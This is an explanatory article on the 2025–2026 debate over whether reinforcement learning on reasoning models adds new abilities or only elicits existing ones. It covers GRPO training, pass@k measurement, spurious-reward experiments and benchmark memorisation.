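# Claims since 2025 that reasoning models and reinforcement learning had reached their limits

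## How reasoning models are trained and what a limit could mean

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both companies trained their models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces attempts at a task and the training procedure makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose steeply.

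From April 2025 on, a number of researchers and commentators argued that the method was already close to its limits, but they meant different things by this. Some compared models before and after RL, some tested models on puzzles of increasing size, some estimated what the next rounds of training would cost, and a few doubted that any amount of such training would lead to general intelligence.

### From predicting text to solving problems

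Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. To make one, developers start with a network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) are random, and train it on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This stage, called pretraining, maximises the average of log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to token xₜ given the preceding tokens.

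According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), every token counts equally in that average, whatever its quality. The model learns to imitate both textbook proofs and botched forum answers. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of mathematics, but the training objective doesn't reward getting a problem right.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds one. A program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution, and the result of the check is the reward. DeepSeek published its recipe in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained a model that it named R1-Zero straight from a base model, with no worked human solutions in between. One update went like this:

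1. The system draws 32 questions, and the current model attempts each of them 16 times. A complete attempt is a rollout. The model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the 16 rollouts differ. Each could run to 32,768 tokens, and late in training to 65,536.
2. A program checks all 512 rollouts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one; for code it compiles the program and runs test cases. Rollouts also earn a reward for keeping to the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
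3. For each question, the algorithm compares every rollout with its group. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. Two brakes, a cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, keep the model from lurching. The cycle then repeats, with new rollouts from the changed model.

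If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures has −0.26. A correct rollout therefore affects the update more when correct rollouts are rare. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces a pointless detour inside a correct solution.

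R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. With one attempt per problem, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer and it rechecked its work more often, though the reward included nothing for either. DeepSeek concluded that RL lets a model develop advanced strategies by itself. The base model may instead have already used those strategies occasionally, with RL making them frequent.

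### Problems that the model never gets right

Under the advantage formula, if all 16 rollouts fail, the mean reward is zero and so is every advantage. The update on that problem is then zero, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues note in *POPE* (2026), and training for longer does not by itself help. A problem that the model always solves also produces no update. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system, therefore filters out both kinds of problem and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results.

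This affects a lot of training data. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on a standard collection of mathematics problems, it produced a correct rollout for fewer than half of them in 32 tries each. In *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), ordinary RL on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts brought little or no improvement. When Qu and colleagues trained on a mixture of 256 easy and 256 hard problems, progress on the hard ones started faster but levelled off lower than with the hard problems alone.

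Giving the model the opening lines of a human solution during training worked better. It then solved about 10% more of the hard problems, and the gain carried over to the same problems without the hint. In a small demonstration with a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until the model succeeded once by luck, after which it learned quickly. For these models at least, finding a first success seems to have been much harder than learning from it.

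Whether a model "never" solves a problem also depends on how long its responses can be. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) includes a test in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could write up to 64,000 tokens per response instead of 16,000. The share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, although the model was unchanged. Many failures under the shorter limit had been unfinished answers.

### Two kinds of compute

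OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, included two charts showing that the model's AIME accuracy rose with RL compute, the computation used in the RL stage of training, and with inference compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it answers. Inference compute grows with the length of the model's chain of thought.

Developers use RL compute once, during training, and inference compute every time the model answers a question. They usually measure compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) or hours of GPU time. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates that R1's RL training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model. Inference compute can also go into several attempts instead of one long one. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per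 problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The benefit of inference compute can depend on RL. Another Epoch AI essay observes that earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from longer thinking until developers applied RL.

Both of OpenAI's charts have a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications: 1, 10, 100. There is a practical reason for this. Training runs differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands, and on an ordinary axis the small ones would all crowd against the left edge. Scores also tend to rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the points fall near a straight line:

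score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

If b is 15 percentage points, going from 30% to 45% takes ten times the compute, reaching 60% takes a hundred times, and reaching 75% takes a thousand times. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses that the chart's steady gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute. OpenAI's caption described the same points as smooth improvement, which is also accurate. Since no score can pass 100%, every such line must eventually flatten, whatever the training method.

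On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced o3, o1's successor, and reported that increasing both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude had again brought clear gains. The first claim about limits appeared that month.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

That first claim depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So for that problem

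pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% in one attempt, about 15% in 16, 47% in 64 and 92% in 256, but if the chance on each attempt is zero, it stays at zero however many attempts the model gets. Testing with a large number of attempts, k, therefore separates problems the model rarely solves from those it never solves, which a single-attempt score hardly does. Researchers use large values of k to estimate a model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems it can solve given many attempts.

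The ranking of two models can change as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. RL might raise that chance to 80% on 80 of them and lower it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 64% of the problems on average, and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, the trained model would solve 80% at least once, and the base model 92%. People who want to use the model will prefer the trained version, but the 256-attempt score is relevant to what a model could solve in principle.

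In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn against putting the observed success rate into the formula, because the result is biased (it comes out too low on average). They instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute what fraction of all possible sets of k attempts contains a correct one:

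1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. For one version of Codex, at least one of 100 samples passed the unit tests on 77.5% of the problems, but the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability passed on only 44.5%. More randomness in sampling helps at large k and hurts at k = 1. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. For this reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read some of the chains of thought by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They also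 concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a solution, so a reasoning boundary is meaningful only at a stated and practical k.

### Four claims that often run together

Yue and colleagues claimed that RL adds no new abilities. On this view RLVR is elicitation, meaning that it makes an ability the base model already has appear more reliably. Their test compares how many problems the trained model and its base model each solve within k attempts. If RL extended a model's reasoning, the trained model should solve more. Evidence against the claim would be a set of problems that the trained model solves by sound reasoning and the base model does not, with a gap that stays open as k grows. The training would have to be RL alone, because distillation, which means training on the written reasoning of a stronger model, can bring in abilities from outside. Even this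 evidence would not be conclusive, because a base model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. RL could also be very useful even if the claim is true, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 1% of the time.

Any one reasoning model will fail beyond some level of difficulty. The more interesting claim is that the method itself has a limit that neither longer chains of thought nor further training will raise. That claim would be weaker if newer models of the same kind solved problems larger than those at which older models' accuracy fell to zero. It would also be weaker if the failures had another cause, such as the cap on response length that produced many apparent failures in *MagicBeanStalk*.

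The claim that more RL compute stops helping may mean that performance levels off as compute increases. A training run that kept improving at ten or a hundred times the compute would be evidence against this. The claim may instead mean that performance keeps rising but further gains become too expensive. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis never flattens, but each step along that axis takes ten times as much compute as the last. Cheaper hardware or a more efficient training recipe would weaken the second claim but not the first. A forecast that RL compute will grow more slowly is a separate claim about how fast developers can add compute. Epoch AI, which made such a forecast, allowed that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast anyway. Better models are therefore weak evidence about these limits unless one can tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

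The last claim, that RL will not lead to general intelligence, is compatible with very fast progress, as Epoch AI's essay on the impact of reasoning models illustrates. Its author put the chance at about 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would outdo top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. He still thought that automating all valuable work would take further breakthroughs, in long-term memory and autonomy among other things, because RL works best where answers are easy to check. Competent work of a kind that no program can easily check would be evidence against this position if the system owed its competence to RL, but new theorems are not. "General intelligence" has no agreed test, though, so anyone making the claim has to say what would count.

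In order of date, the main claims of 2025 were these:

- **April:** Yue and colleagues report that base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k, and conclude that current RLVR adds no new reasoning abilities.
- **May:** Josh You of Epoch AI forecasts that the growth of RL compute could slow within about a year. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) carries the forecast to a wider audience on 15 May.
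- **June:** Researchers at Apple report an accuracy collapse, a fall to near zero, when reasoning models face puzzles above a certain size.
- **August:** OpenAI releases GPT-5, and some commentators take its reception as a sign that progress is slowing.
- **September:** Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, argues that language models lack the kind of learning from experience that general intelligence needs.
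- **October:** Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticises RL as a way of learning and expects general intelligence to take about a decade. On 20 October Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that cheap scaling of RL is nearly over.
- **November:** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, says that scaling up current methods will no longer be enough and that the field needs new ideas.

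## The April 2025 finding that base models solve as many problems given enough tries

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University compared RL-trained models with the base models they were trained from, giving both up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the trained models did far better. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and in most comparisons moved ahead. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, but does not add new ones. Their paper won one of the three runner-up awards at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Much of the later research on RL is an attempt to explain these results or to show that they don't reflect a real limit of RL.

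### Curves that cross

Most of the tests used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers also tested a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion parameters as a check on another family. For the main mathematics comparisons, they used RL-trained versions released by other teams. Those teams had mostly used GRPO, the algorithm in DeepSeek's recipe that compares each rollout with its group.

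The base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Both used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off the least likely ones. The number of attempts, k, went up to 128 on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on small sets of competition problems such as the 2024 AIME.

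On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base model improved faster with more attempts and overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level problems in mathematics and the sciences, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts per problem, a difference of roughly two dozen problems. The group also tested two RL-trained models known for high AIME scores, and their initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared with more attempts. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, though the starting models in those tests had usually already received some instruction training. The programming result matters because a wrong program rarely passes all its unit tests by luck.

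Two problems are enough to produce such a crossing. Suppose that a base model solves each problem 2% of the time, and that after RL it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. At k = 1, the base model averages 2% and the trained model 45%. At k = 256, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve one but never solves the other, so it scores 50%. The curves cross at about 35 attempts.

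The real results look like a milder version of this. After RL, more of the Minerva problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates such as 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

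To track the change during training, Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems with eight rollouts per problem. They tested it on 821 similar problems it had not seen. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
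| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the last 300 steps of training, from step 150 to step 450, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the new problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

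The group then compared six RL algorithms by what they call the sampling efficiency gap, which is the percentage of problems the base model solves within 256 tries (pass@256) minus the percentage the trained model solves in one (pass@1). The gap was about 44 points for GRPO (69.1 against 25.1) and above 40 for all six, so changing the algorithm made little difference.

Summaries of the paper tend to omit that three of the six algorithms in the same comparison ended level with the base model or slightly above it at k = 256 on the new problems, and that all six ended above it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The margins were at most about a point. After a short training run, the trained models solved about as many problems as the base model, and a clear loss appeared only when GRPO training continued.

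Drawing 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of eight raised the trained model's scores at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Making the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, closed only part of the gap. Penalizing the trained model for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

After distillation, unlike after RL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 solved substantially more problems than its base model at every number of tries tested. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve, which makes the lack of one after RL more informative. However, the comparison doesn't show how R1 acquired that reasoning. R1 had itself been trained with RL, starting from a far larger base model.

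### From "solved once" to "already able"

The conclusion that RL adds no abilities depends on both the measured crossing curves and the assumption that a model can solve a problem if one of its several hundred attempts succeeds.

In the two-problem example, 256 attempts by the base model contain about five correct answers to each problem, but these are of little use to anyone who can't tell which answers are correct.

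Success rates also multiply across the steps of a task. If a task consists of ten steps, each as hard as a problem in the example, the base model completes all ten about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task in 35% of its attempts. RL that only made existing steps reliable could therefore let a model complete long tasks that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Competition problems with fairly short solutions leave little room for this effect to appear. "Elicitation" may therefore be a misleading description of what RL does for a whole task, even if it is accurate for each step.

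Lucky guesses also weaken the premise. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They then read every chain of thought that had led to a correct answer on the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven of these hardest problems. It had at least one sound chain for five of them, and one other case was ambiguous. The trained model had at least one sound chain for four of six. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one.

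These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but the AIME check covers very few problems, and judging whether a chain of thought is correct is difficult. The paper prints one base-model response as correct even though it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then puts the deductions at 805 instead of 905. The final answer of 73 is right because the two errors cancel.

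The strongest form of the paper's claim, that the base model's output already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained model, rests partly on a perplexity analysis. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model assigns to each token. The researchers picked two AIME problems at random, drew 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from its RL-trained version, and computed the base model's perplexity on every response. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the base model assigned their tokens relatively high probability.

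The perplexity analysis covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones. If five decisive tokens in a 1,000-token chain had a probability of 0.001 each instead of 0.8, the perplexity would rise by only about 3%, although the whole chain would be some 300 trillion times less likely. The analysis shows that the trained model writes in a way familiar to the base model, but not that the base model would find the same key step.

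The study was also small: no model had more than 32 billion parameters, and the group's own training run lasted 450 steps, against 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to "current" methods and leave open whether much more RL would take a model past its base. They attribute the limit to the space of possible texts, which is far too large to search blindly. Starting from a pretrained model makes the search feasible but also keeps it close to what the model already writes. To get past this, they suggest better exploration, longer scaling, and training in which a model acts over many turns and learns from the feedback.

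### Counting only sound reasoning

Microsoft Research Asia published a reply in June 2025. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts right answers reached through wrong reasoning. The paper's alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct.

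Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up again. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed the Minerva result to its physics problems and free-form answers, which the RL training data had not included.

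There were too many chains to read by hand, so the group used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge them. The model judged each chain several times, and the group reported results under a lenient rule (one approval is enough), a strict rule (every verdict must be favourable) and a majority vote. The lead on the AIME held under all three. The group also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated votes reduce random error but not a bias shared across the votes, and a judge trained on long, careful reasoning might favour chains written in that style.

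The paper also offers a theorem about why a reward for correct answers should improve the reasoning behind them. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With large groups of rollouts, the average advantage, the quantity that decides whether GRPO makes a rollout more or less likely, is

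(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. As long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, GRPO on average makes it more common, though nobody grades it.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes the model already produces some sound chains of reasoning. If p is zero, training has nothing to reinforce. The theorem describes how training makes rare sound reasoning frequent, which is still elicitation. The AIME comparison is a more serious challenge to Yue and colleagues, because the base model reached some of its correct answers without valid reasoning. But a gap that persists at 1,024 attempts may still be a difference in frequency, for example between a model that reasons soundly once in 5,000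 attempts and one that does so half the time.

### Gains that a falling total can hide

Pass@256 is a total across problems, so it can fall even as a model learns to solve new ones, if the model loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary RL makes this outcome likely.

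Their argument starts from the small number of attempts at each problem during training. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the observed success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the probability that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)²⁵⁶, about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. But it can still narrow the model's output, and because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, its performance on others may fall. Most updates in a standard run are of this kind.

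The observed success rate is only a rough guide, because a problem with a true rate of 0.2% will occasionally produce a correct rollout by luck, yet its pass@256 is just 40%. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, 97% of the possible benefit was still in problems that had produced no correct rollout.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, making 20 passes through the set. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

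In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO produces no update when every rollout fails, but this experiment used a variant that gives each failure a reward of −1 regardless of how the other rollouts did. The update makes the sampled wrong attempts less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. It tended to fall when the researchers restricted the updates to problems with more successes.

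This is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects pass@256. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. The group calculated that a problem with a 99% chance of being solved within 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of producing eight failures in a row.

Tracking individual problems gives more direct evidence. On three held-out benchmarks, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes of ordinary training, the model solved 70 of them at least once. It solved 43 of those 70 exactly once, which chance could easily explain. Only three were solved five or more times. For a single problem, that many correct attempts would be unlikely if the success rate hadn't changed, but among 265 problems a few such cases could still be luck. By the end of training, 38 of the 265 counted as solved,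 but the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Training therefore probably did make some new problems solvable, but far fewer than the headline count suggests.

The losses seem avoidable. Chen and colleagues tried a method that gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves in at least four of eight attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, the standard RL algorithm GRPO lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%, while the new method kept it at 78.5%. On the 2025 AIME, the new method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Single-attempt accuracy still improved a great deal, though slightly less than with GRPO. These results come from single runs with one 7-billion-parameter model.

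### Which problems a trained model loses

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026), Zhou sorts problems by how often the base model solves them to try to identify those at risk. He expects the damage to fall on "boundary problems", which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

The proposed mechanism is that training samples too few correct answers to problems the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer in 92% of cases, and at 5% it contains none in 66%. Training on such a problem therefore rarely reinforces the right approach. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared parameters and make the output less varied, so the rare correct approach can disappear before the model samples it often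 enough for training to reinforce it. Under this explanation, the loss affects only problems that the base model solves rarely, not those it solves easily or never.

Zhou's remedy is to apply GRPO only to problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and to penalise any drift from the base model on the rest. He reports that this method achieved a pass@256 of 73.0% on olympiad-level problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO, averaged over three training runs.

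These figures should be treated with caution. On both benchmarks, the scores for the base model and one of the GRPO runs match to the decimal scores that Yue and colleagues had already published, although Zhou describes a longer run with larger batches. The paper also reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall. The mechanism is plausible even without these figures. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 120 of the 152 problems that disappeared were ones the base model had answered correctly in fewer than five of 256 attempts. This fits the mechanism, though sampling noise would also remove such problems first.

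Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a proof of a stronger claim. In his mathematical model, a language model chooses at random among a fixed set of solution strategies, and RL changes the probability of each. Since the probabilities add up to one, RL can make some strategies more likely only by making others less likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, then every improvement in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If success rates fall on the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k.

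The curves need not cross if a strategy that RL favours can also solve those hardest problems. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, moving probability to it does not make any problem less likely to be solved.

Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This is close to an assumption of his model, in which the strategies and each one's chance of solving a given problem are fixed, so training can't improve a strategy or create a new one. The dispute is over whether RL does either in a real language model. More narrowly, the theorem shows how a loss at large k can follow from the training itself, without any flaw in the particular algorithm.

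*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a reason why studies disagree. The researchers first trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes far more common than others, and then applied RL. RL on the common classes reduced the share of images that the network could classify correctly given several attempts. RL on the rare classes first raised that share and then lowered it, as the network forgot the common classes. The share did not fall for a network that began RL with random parameters and so had nothing to forget.

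Nguyen and colleagues report a similar trade-off in language models. Training on hard problems raises average performance only slightly but does the most to extend the range of problems a model can solve, and long training on them makes the model worse at easier ones. In mathematics, which base models already know well, this forgetting can cancel the gains. There is little to forget on unfamiliar tasks, such as the synthetic puzzles on which other groups have seen pass@k grow. If they are right, the April 2025 result depends a good deal on having come mainly from tests in mathematics and programming, where pretraining is strongest.

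### Adding a teacher's solutions

One way to help a model with problems it never solves is to train it on solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times, to identify those it rarely or never solves. It then trains on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a stronger model. Finally, it trains with ordinary GRPO on problems from a suitable range of difficulty.

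Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these.

The title credits RL with this, but using the teacher's solutions is distillation, if only a small amount. Yue and colleagues had already said that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The comparison covers the base model, plain RL and the full procedure, but not a version given the teacher's solutions without RL, so one can't tell how much each contributed. It is still interesting that a few dozen examples per round might be enough.

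Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, one of the five models, a DeepSeek model, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% of them in 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. A limit on response length or a mismatch in answer format could produce such a score. If so, training that only taught the model to finish and format its answers would appear to have expanded its reasoning.

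The same doubt applies to a result that would otherwise count directly against the April 2025 finding. RL without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three benchmarks, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, and did better than the curriculum on two of them.

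## Random rewards and better sampling as substitutes for training

If RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, as Yue and colleagues concluded, then other ways of bringing out those abilities should also raise scores. Researchers have tested this by training models with rewards that contain no information about which answers are right, and by sampling more carefully from base models without further training. On some small models, both methods have produced scores close to those from ordinary RL.

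### Five ways to reward the same model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They repeated the training with different reward rules and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Rollouts that earn it | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
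|---|---|---|
| True | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the starting model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that true rewards did. Rewarding one rollout in a thousand at random also eventually produced a gain.

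In other model families, including Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, random and incorrect rewards generally changed performance little or made it worse. OLMo 2 improved clearly only with true rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards worked clearly better than the others on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

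Much of the gain on MATH500 came from the model writing Python code more often. Before RL, it already did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Shao and colleagues then made the model without RL begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

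This is strong evidence that at least the random-reward gains came from elicitation. True rewards seem to have done more than elicit existing abilities, since the model's use of code first rose and then declined as it became better at solving problems in words.

### How noise could favour old habits

Random rewards should have no systematic effect, because a rollout's advantage is then zero on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect they observed to clipping, which caps the size of each change in DeepSeek's recipe. With a typical cap of 20%, once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value when the rollouts were drawn, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once the probability has fallen more than 20% below that value, only the upward push remains.

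The cap limits common tokens less than rare ones. A token with a probability of 0.10 reaches its cap at 0.12, but one at 0.85 would reach its cap only at 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. The more common token can therefore be pushed up at the floor but never pushed down at the cap. Over many updates, this makes the model more likely to write what it already tends to write. When the group turned clipping off, the gain was no longer reliable, though some runs still improved by chance.

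### Had Qwen seen the test?

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a less favorable explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many MATH500 problems in pretraining. When they gave it only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the model came out, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

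Wu and colleagues tested RL on problems that no model could have memorised by generating random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. They rewarded answers for being close to the true value, because exact matches were too rare. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by its starting version. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

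The memorisation is well established, but its role in the random-reward gains is less certain. Besides being new to the model, long arithmetic offers less choice of method than competition mathematics, so making the model's usual method more common may not help much.

Memorisation could also have affected the April 2025 result by inflating base models' scores over many attempts. Qwen2.5-7B completed 4 of the 30 truncated problems from the 2024 AIME. But it completed only 1 of the 272 from Minerva, where base models also overtook their trained versions.

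The models' scores before RL are another weak point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and those from official releases and standardised tests. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template made the base model perform much worse. Much of the apparent gain from RL only returned the model to the score it gets without the template when it always picks the most likely next token.

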